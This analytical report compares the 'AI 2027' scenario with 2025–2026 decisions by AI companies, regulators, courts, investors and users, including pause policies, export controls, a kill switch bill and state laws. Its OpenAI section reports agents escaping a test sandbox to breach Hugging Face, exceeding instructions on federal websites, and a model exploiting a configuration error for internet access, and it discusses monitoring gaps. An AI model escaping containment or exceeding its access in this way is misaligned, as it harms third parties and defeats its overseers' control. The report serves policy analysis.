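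*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' observations of 43 games over four years. Races between players made the simulated world less stable, and companies' interests often clashed with those of their governments. Cybersecurity was very important, as it is in the AI Futures exercise, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. International agreements came up repeatedly, but players had trouble making them hold. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, China's early proposal for arms control fails.

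A game that seats rival governments next to rival companies and sets out to simulate a race will tend to produce one, so Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) went too far in reporting that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. It is more informative that players who knew the danger still found it hard to stop, but this finding comes from facilitators' impressions of their own games, with no sessions under different rules for comparison.

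The two programmes' similar results don't count as two independent tests, because both programmes give their main roles to governments and companies. Axios mentions no judge, investor or customer among the roles in *Intelligence Rising*. If such actors could slow a race, neither game would be a good way to find out.

The AI Futures Project could test whether company insiders still decide most games when outsiders have roles, with few changes to its exercise. A game with 14 players has room for a judge, a large investor and a major customer. The organisers could run 20 sessions with those roles and 20 without, assign players to sessions at random, and write down beforehand how quickly a court can act and what a customer's contract allows. In half of each set, the scenario could start in 2026, before the data centres for takeoff are built. If insiders still decided nearly every game, the company-centred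 plot would have passed a fairer test than it has had so far, although the result would still depend on someone's decision about how a judge would rule.

Players are subject to the effect Koehler described. For four hours they treat a fast takeoff as true and work out what follows, which is the kind of task that makes a claim seem more likely. Adler says in his title that the simulation changed how he thinks about AI risk, and the AI Futures Project reports that many participants have found it useful for their thinking. They may have learned something real about how governments and companies could behave. The organisers could separate this learning from the effect of imagining by asking players for their forecasts before and after, and by giving some of them a session in which no takeoff happens.

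## What companies and governments decided in 2025 and 2026

Since *AI 2027* appeared, real companies and officials have faced decisions much like those the scenario gives to OpenBrain and the White House. They have dropped a safety promise, halted training, taken models off the market and passed laws. These events show who acts first in practice and how long it takes everyone else to find out. They can't show how people would behave during takeoff, because they all happened before AI had automated AI research.

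| When | Decision | Who decided | Who knew first | How outsiders learned | What could be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | California, New York and Illinois pass laws on frontier AI | State legislators and governors | Anyone who followed the bills | Public debate | All of it, by the states or by Congress |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Its chief executive and board | Anthropic's leaders | Anthropic published the new policy | Anthropic could restore the promise at any time |
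| June 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models | The Commerce Secretary | Officials, then Anthropic | Anthropic announced it the same day | The department lifted the controls after 18 days |
| June 2026 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to vetted partners | The government asked and OpenAI agreed | Officials and OpenAI | News reports | OpenAI could widen the release later |
| July and August 2026 | OpenAI slows down after its agents attack another company | OpenAI | The victim, which didn't know who the attacker was | Both companies published accounts | The slowdown, but not the attack |
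| July 2026 | Two members of Congress propose a "kill switch" law | Nobody yet | The sponsors | The sponsors announced it | Nothing, because a bill has no legal force |
| September 2026 | OpenAI halts training of its most capable models | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's statement | Training resumed on 1 October |

A few people in a company or a government department made most of these decisions before anyone else could comment. In 2026 the public usually heard about them within days, often because someone had a reason to publish. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the public learns nothing important about OpenBrain's research between January and July 2027.

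### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development if a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without the promise to pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

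Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also said that the US government had moved slowly on AI safety and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. In Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that if the company stopped while others went ahead, it would lose credibility when talking about risks.

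The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to overlook danger, because the people who judged whether a model had crossed a threshold worked for the company that would then have to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote that this created pressure to underplay what the models could do.

Williams and Freund point out that the promise had always been weaker than it looked. From its second version, the policy had a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer was more critical, objecting that Anthropic writes "cannot" where "will not" would be more accurate. On either view, a pause depended on Anthropic's leaders choosing to do it, and no outsider could have enforced it.

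Anthropic still promises to follow its original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals. Under the same promise, OpenBrain in *AI 2027* would probably be free to continue, because it is only two months ahead of DeepCent.

Anthropic's old policy required it to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher. The new policy has a single threshold for automated research, a model that could make two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year, and it doesn't commit Anthropic to making that case. By the autumn, METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up put Anthropic close to the new threshold.

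In return, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover an internal model if the company thinks that model poses significantly more risk than its public ones. METR's November review examined one of these reports. Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more positively partly because of the reports, although they note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic can also change the policy again, and had already updated it by 26 May, three months after the overhaul.

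### OpenAI slows down twice

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the attack had surprised OpenAI's officials.

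Insiders in *AI 2027* usually know more about what their agents have done than staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did. OpenBrain's safety team suspects Agent-4 before anyone outside the project knows the model exists, whereas an outsider caught OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a gap in monitoring that may help to explain why. The company had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and didn't monitor every run in which a model could use tools. After the attack on Hugging Face became public, Anthropic and Meta discovered similar breaches by their own agents, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (2026).

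OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then let work resume gradually under tighter controls. On 6 August it concluded that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model that hadn't taken part in the attack. This meant Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this conclusion the next day, along with a pause on internal Astra work that didn't meet new security rules.

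On 18 August the company disclosed a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for doing tasks well. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

Like OpenBrain's chief executive in October 2027, OpenAI responded with more safety training and monitoring, but it also stopped work it wanted to do. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

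Outside pressure may have contributed. Just over a week before the 18 August announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) raised the question of how much this had influenced OpenAI. The company had already restricted its research clusters in July and work on Astra on 7 August, so his threat can't have caused those steps. It could have influenced the two-week pause, but OpenAI wouldn't tell reporters when the pause began.

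OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the slowdown. It went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying customers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). By then OpenAI had classed the model as critical, and it limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

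Later that month OpenAI halted training again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed this. OpenAI later said it had also halted training because one of its internal research models had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access.

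OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. In between, outsiders could have believed that OpenAI's most capable models weren't advancing. A legislator or a rival can't rely on a pause that a company can end without telling anyone. By late October OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found new vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

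### Executives and employees appeal to the public

By September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown, Condon reported. In the scenarios they could settle the matter among themselves, but in reality each could slow down only one company, and an agreement between them might break competition law. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work needn't wait for one, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

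President Trump was unwilling to help. He had just agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but he told reporters that America wouldn't be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders ask a doubtful President why they should stop when they are winning. In September 2026 the President made that argument himself, while company leaders called for a slowdown. If those calls were sincere, the scenario was wrong about who would press for speed. But a chief executive can call for everyone to slow down while still training models at full speed, and OpenAI restarted its training within days of Trump's refusal.

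Employees also went public, and more than 1,200 AI workers signed a petition. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, and he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

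Coxon and Robinson gave up the inside influence that Scott Alexander wanted safety-minded employees to keep when they resigned. Public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon left, but OpenAI's rogue agents were in the news at the same time, so his resignation doesn't explain the whole surge. In *AI 2027*, the public hears from a worried employee only when someone leaks a memo, two months before superintelligence. Coxon and Robinson spoke under their own names, while a legislature still had time to respond.

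### The Commerce Department stops a release

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter saying that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline the same day, only days after releasing Fable 5 widely, as AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported. It switched them off for everyone, including Americans, because it could not check users' nationality in real time, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

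Export rules let the department require a licence from one company by letter, without first writing a rule for the whole industry. Lutnick could do this with only his own signature, whereas in *AI 2027* the White House gets its share of control over OpenBrain by amending a contract, which OpenBrain must also sign. Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July, after the controls had ended, that the decision had gone through no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

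The government didn't publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out, so the public learned about it from Anthropic. In late June officials let the company give access to specific trusted partners. They lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would be available worldwide the next day, according to DW. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order unprecedented because the department had used technology-transfer laws to control the mere use of a model. The order lasted 18 days, which left little time for a court to decide whether the department could legally use the laws this way.

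The episode supports *AI 2027*'s claim that the executive branch is the actor most able to stop a leading company. It also weakens the objection that the scenario's White House acts implausibly fast, since officials took two leading models off the market with no visible delay. However, sending a letter is much simpler than creating a committee like the one in the scenario.

A similar letter would have done little about Agent-4. The order to Anthropic limited who could use the models but, as lawyers and reporters described it, the company could still train new ones and its American staff could still use them. OpenBrain, which runs Agent-4 internally, would have lost the help of its foreign researchers, but 300,000 copies of Agent-4 could have continued the work.

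Whether the letter is evidence against insiders deciding the outcome depends on who counts as an insider. Lutnick was hardly part of Anthropic's circle, and his department restricted the company's products while the Pentagon was also in dispute with it. That doesn't fit well with scenarios in which a company and its allies in government decide the outcome together. But a small group made the decision in private, without Congress, a court or a formal review by other departments, and customers found out when the models stopped working. The record so far fits a weaker version of the scenarios' claim, in which a few people decide but a company's leaders aren't always among them.

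### Testing without published rules

OpenAI at first limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request, DW reported. Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

President Trump issued an executive order on AI on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Companies that have just seen a competitor lose two products overnight have good reason to treat the voluntary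 framework as mandatory.

In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell what officials test for, whether any model has failed, or who would make the final decision. In an ordinary licensing system, applicants know what they have to show and how to appeal. The framework is the closest real counterpart to the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, which the public knows about but can't observe. The committee has more power, since it can vote to stop OpenBrain using Agent-4 internally, while the federal framework concerns access before release.

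The attack on Hugging Face showed why that difference matters. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) attributed the hack to GPT-5.6. The government had just asked OpenAI to restrict which customers could use that model, but vetting customers couldn't have prevented the attack, because the agents escaped during OpenAI's own tests. Checks that apply only at release don't cover the period before release, when the most important events in *AI 2027* take place.

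### A kill switch bill

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models were behind the attack. They want the largest developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. In an emergency, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office.

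According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model above a certain size, and a company that defied a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That would hurt most companies, but it would be less than 4 per cent of OpenBrain's income in October 2027, when its annual revenue is $191 billion, or about $523 million a day. A company in that position might pay the fine unless it feared what the government would do next.

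According to Tom's Hardware, the emergency power applies when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. If a court took "deployed" to mean released to customers, the law would have the same loophole that OpenBrain uses to keep Britain uninformed about Agent-3. Under that reading, the power also would not have covered the attack that prompted the bill, even if that attack had been catastrophic.

A bill this detailed probably took more than two days to write, so the sponsors may have had a draft ready and taken the opportunity to introduce it. In June, Moran had introduced a separate bill that would require developers to report safety incidents. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER AI Act, and Trahan told Nextgov/FCW that "Congress is struggling to keep up" with the companies. On 3 September, two lawmakers proposed the first bill to pause AI development.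 Semafor called the bill largely symbolic.

Voters may want stricter regulation than this. In February, Transformer reported on a poll of competitive House districts by an advocacy group's sister organisation. Asked to choose between a ban on AI development and no regulation, 62 per cent of respondents chose the ban and 20 per cent chose no regulation. When they could choose safety rules instead, respondents strongly preferred them to both.

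Congress looks more involved in reality than in *AI 2027*. Its members have questioned officials and written bills while models are still far from superintelligence. But a bill has no legal effect unless it becomes law, and any bill that this Congress hasn't passed lapses when its term ends on 3 January 2027.

### Three state laws

State legislators have gone further than Congress. California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025, five months after *AI 2027* appeared and before any of the decisions above. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties of large developers.

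| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to those in California and New York, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

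Company insiders influenced these laws but didn't control them. Anthropic says its policy and those that followed it at OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped inform the rules in California and New York. California's SB 53 now requires the developers it covers to have a framework, which used to be voluntary, but they still decide what it promises. They can change it if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, and the law doesn't require them to promise a pause.

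SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's emergency services office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain begins withholding Agent-2 from the public in January 2027. If the company operated in California and obeyed the law, a summary covering that model would normally reach state officials by about April. That is a month before the scenario says Britain has not been told about Agent-3, and six months before the leak to *The New York Times*. The law's whistleblower rules might also have protected some of the employees whom OpenBrain forces out in May.

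Those officials would have little power to act on what they read. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so the officials couldn't simply publish them, and SB 53 gives them no authority to stop a company from using a model. OpenBrain could also write a reassuring summary if its tests had missed the problem, as OpenAI's monitoring apparently did before July. Fines would do little to deter OpenBrain, because New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which the company earns in less than three minutes by October 2027.

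Congress could also replace all three state laws with a weaker or stronger national one. According to Transformer, the White House reportedly asked the speaker of Florida's House of Representatives to block state AI regulation. In *AI 2027*, overriding state laws is one of the favours the government can do for OpenBrain.

Illinois's audits would partly address the problem of companies assessing themselves, because an independent auditor could check whether a developer was following its own framework. But the audits start in 2028, too late for the takeoff in *AI 2027* and just after Kokotajlo's August median forecast for an automated coder.

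## What courts, investors, customers and users changed in 2025 and 2026

Courts, investors and customers have been much more active in reality than in *AI 2027*. Since early 2025, outsiders have sued frontier AI companies, paid for their data centres, complained about their products and switched to cheaper ones. A company that only has to pay money can carry on as before, so it matters whether any of this changed what a company built, what it released or how much computing power it could afford.

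### Customers sue over a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, hoping to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that customers get less for their money when rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

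The subscribers also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort. The subscribers see the statement as a sign that coordination had already begun, although the employees saw the pressure as a reason to coordinate.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company choosing on its own to slow down. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). By their reasoning, OpenAI's pauses that summer were lawful, as is OpenBrain's solo slowdown in *AI 2027*. But a company that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals, which is why Amodei wanted the companies to slow down together.

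To win, the subscribers have to prove an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough by itself to support such a lawsuit, so four executives backing the same idea on the same day may not be enough either. Competition law was affecting the companies before anyone sued. Amodei raised the antitrust problem in his essay and asked for a waiver because of it. The Defense Production Act can also protect companies that carry out a voluntary agreement the government has approved. In both cases, company leaders would need an official's permission to slow down together, and a subscriber could ask a judge whether the permission was valid.

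If this lawsuit takes as long to reach trial as the Google search case did, it will go to trial in August 2029. A judge could block a formal pact much sooner. Blocking it during a takeoff would keep the companies racing.

### Lawsuits over copyright and control

A lawsuit by book authors cost Anthropic $1.5 billion but didn't force it to withdraw or retrain any model. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training an AI on books was fair use, which American law allows without the author's permission, but that Anthropic had no right to keep a library of pirated copies. That September Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books and to destroy the pirated files. Three days earlier it had announced $13 billion in new funding. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, it would take in $1.5 billion in about eight days.

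The case could have ended much worse for Anthropic. A court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully copies, which for 480,000 books comes to $72 billion, about 40 per cent of what investors then thought Anthropic was worth. For a few months in 2025, a judge and a group of authors had real influence over whether the company could afford to continue. If Alsup had also ruled against training itself, every frontier company would have faced similar claims.

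Other plaintiffs have had less effect. Musk sought $150 billion from OpenAI for moving away from its original non-profit form, but a jury rejected the claim in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Transformer reported that OpenAI's lawyers tried before the trial to stop the AI researcher Stuart Russell from testifying, arguing that Musk wanted him to present "dystopian scenarios" to the jury. In June a judge dismissed a claim by Musk's company xAI that OpenAI had induced an engineer to steal xAI's trade secrets (Reuters, *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). In September an appeals court upheld the dismissal of programmers' lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Microsoft of taking their code (Law360, *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*).

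The attorneys general of Delaware and California won more from OpenAI than Musk did. A non-profit controlled OpenAI's business, and the attorneys general could have gone to court to stop OpenAI from restructuring. In May 2025, after talking to them, OpenAI dropped a plan to end the non-profit's control. The terms they agreed with OpenAI that October let a safety committee of the non-profit's board stop the release of a model. Altman was still defending the arrangement in September 2026, when he said OpenAI had put up with a complicated structure because it needs to make decisions that don't obviously serve its shareholders (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

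### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

The Pentagon tried and failed to change Anthropic's terms for using Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with it in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a later court opinion. According to Transformer, officials were considering forcing the company to comply under the Defense Production Act.

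After Anthropic refused, Hegseth declared its technology a supply chain risk on 3 March. Three days later, his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Anthropic's refusal shows that a real company may not accept the government's contract terms as readily as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic partly because it had other suppliers, including xAI, which had just agreed to the use of Grok in classified systems. OpenBrain would be much harder to replace because it is months ahead of everyone else, so officials would have more reason to compromise with it or take it over.

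Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that an AI with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

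The military can therefore still exclude Claude, but Anthropic can do business with the rest of the government and with contractors for their other work. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

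Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. It kept both restrictions, and its quarterly revenue still grew twelvefold in a year. The appeals court ruled almost seven months after the designation, by which time most of the nine-month takeoff in *AI 2027* would have been over.

### Investors pay for more computing power

On the scenario's chart, OpenBrain has revenue of $35 billion in 2026. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, including $17 billion in the third quarter, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Even if its sales stopped growing, it would finish the year with about $50 billion, more than the chart or Dean's higher forecast of $45 billion. Customers have provided the revenue the scenario requires, even though AI has progressed more slowly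 than in the scenario. Most of Anthropic's revenue came from metered use of its models, with less from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). That broadly fits FutureSearch's expectation that growth would depend on AI doing people's work.

Costs have also grown. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The company mainly blamed computing power bought on short contracts, which costs much more than computing power booked years ahead. Without a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

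Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure, to get cheaper computing power. This is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, although only $70 billion is due within 12 months. Such commitments make it harder to slow down, so investors and suppliers can push a company to move faster without asking it to. If Anthropic stopped training for six months, it would still owe its suppliers, and if the pause also hurt sales, it would have less money to pay them.

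In February OpenAI cut its target for computing spending by 2030 from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion, and it dropped near-term plans to build its own data centres in favour of deals with cloud companies, Transformer reported. Money was probably part of the reason, since the old target was five times the annual revenue that OpenAI told investors to expect by 2030. No lawsuit or protest in 2025 or 2026 reduced planned computing power by as much.

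Anthropic's share offering on 19 November had the opposite effect. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), which more than covers the next year's commitments. The company sold the shares at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reported that the shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on the first day, while American share indexes hit seven-month lows. Two months earlier, Amodei had written that companies must slow down. The buyers may have doubted that Anthropic would, or they may have expected good profits at a slower pace, and the share price is consistent with both.

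OpenAI put off its own offering until at least 2027. Altman told *Fortune* in September that, with so much happening in safety, it was "an ill-advised moment to go public". That can't be the whole explanation, because the delay was already under discussion in June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was then holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. SpaceX's newly listed shares had also jumped and then tumbled. The wait could cost OpenAI some money, because Amazon put $50 billion into OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in February on terms that could reportedly depend on whether OpenAI went public or reached AGI. Altman postponed the offering anyway, so his investors' wishes evidently didn't decide the timing.

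Investors can act far faster than courts. In February, share prices fell after Alap Shah and James van Geelen published a scenario in which AI causes a financial crisis, though nobody can be sure the scenario caused the fall. A similar fall in the two months after the leak in *AI 2027* would make it harder for OpenBrain to raise money, even before Congress held a hearing.

### What users won

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users who missed the older model's warmth protested, some as if they had lost a friend, and within about a day Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

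Complaints had a more useful result in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o absurdly flattering. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. The company's tests had looked good, although some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Users knew more about this fault than most of the people who had built the model, much as hospitals did with the sepsis tool that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

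### Competition and the missing leader

Competition has changed what companies release as well as what they charge. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model that anyone could download. Altman said soon afterwards that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models. In August OpenAI published the weights of a language model for the first time since 2019, though it kept its best models closed.

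Price cuts in new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Nolan suggests that cheaper competitors may have been responsible. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, about a tenth less than it would have risen otherwise, and the loss was far too small to stop a training run.

The market also fits badly with a story in which one company leads throughout. In the autumn of 2025, investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion and Anthropic at $183 billion. By May 2026 Anthropic was worth $965 billion, and its offering in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion, well above the $1 trillion that OpenAI had hoped for. A reader who identified OpenBrain with OpenAI in 2025 would have had good reason to choose Anthropic instead a year later. These changes show that customers and investors can move tens of billions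 of dollars from one company to another within a year, which would make it hard for a leader to keep the funding advantage that OpenBrain enjoys. They don't show which company has the best unreleased model.

Competition can also make companies more secretive. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of creating more than 24,000 fake accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. If every release helps competitors catch up, a company that can wait has a reason to keep its best model to itself.

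### Whether the pressure reaches internal models

The users' protests changed which models ChatGPT offered but had no visible effect on what OpenAI ran in its own research. In AI 2027, users could not have protested against Agent-4 in the same way, because nobody outside OpenBrain could use it. The Pentagon's designation restricts who may use Claude for military work, but Anthropic could have run any model internally however the judges ruled. The best-known power of OpenAI's safety committee is to stop a release, which would not affect a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

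The copyright case exposed how Anthropic had collected its training data, and it ended with the company destroying files that no customer had seen. But Anthropic downloaded the pirated books in 2021 and 2022, and the settlement came in 2025. Courts can force a company to hand over internal documents, but usually long after the company made the decisions they describe.

Investors now get some information much sooner. A company listed in the United States must report its results every quarter, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic's warning about its own research threshold, for example, appeared in a securities filing. But shareholders don't get a vote on training runs under securities law, and a company can describe a risk in general terms without naming the model. Amodei promised more in September, when he said that Anthropic would give independent evaluators permanent access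 like that of its employees. They could see internal models that customers can't, but their access would depend on Anthropic's permission.

Financial pressure is the kind most likely to affect internal models, since the same computing power can serve customers or run research, but the evidence favours the sceptics. At the end of September Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion a quarter, so it could have paid for a nine-month takeoff without any revenue from customers. Those expenses had risen by 65 per cent in one quarter. If they kept rising at that rate, the next nine months would cost about $155 billion, which Anthropic could still cover with the proceeds of its share offering. A boycott that began at the start of takeoff would therefore probably come too late.

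Suppliers have more leverage because Anthropic relies on short contracts, which give data-centre owners regular chances to raise prices or refuse to renew. That leverage may weaken, as Anthropic plans to replace these contracts with cheaper long-term capacity on Anthropic Direct, its own dedicated infrastructure.
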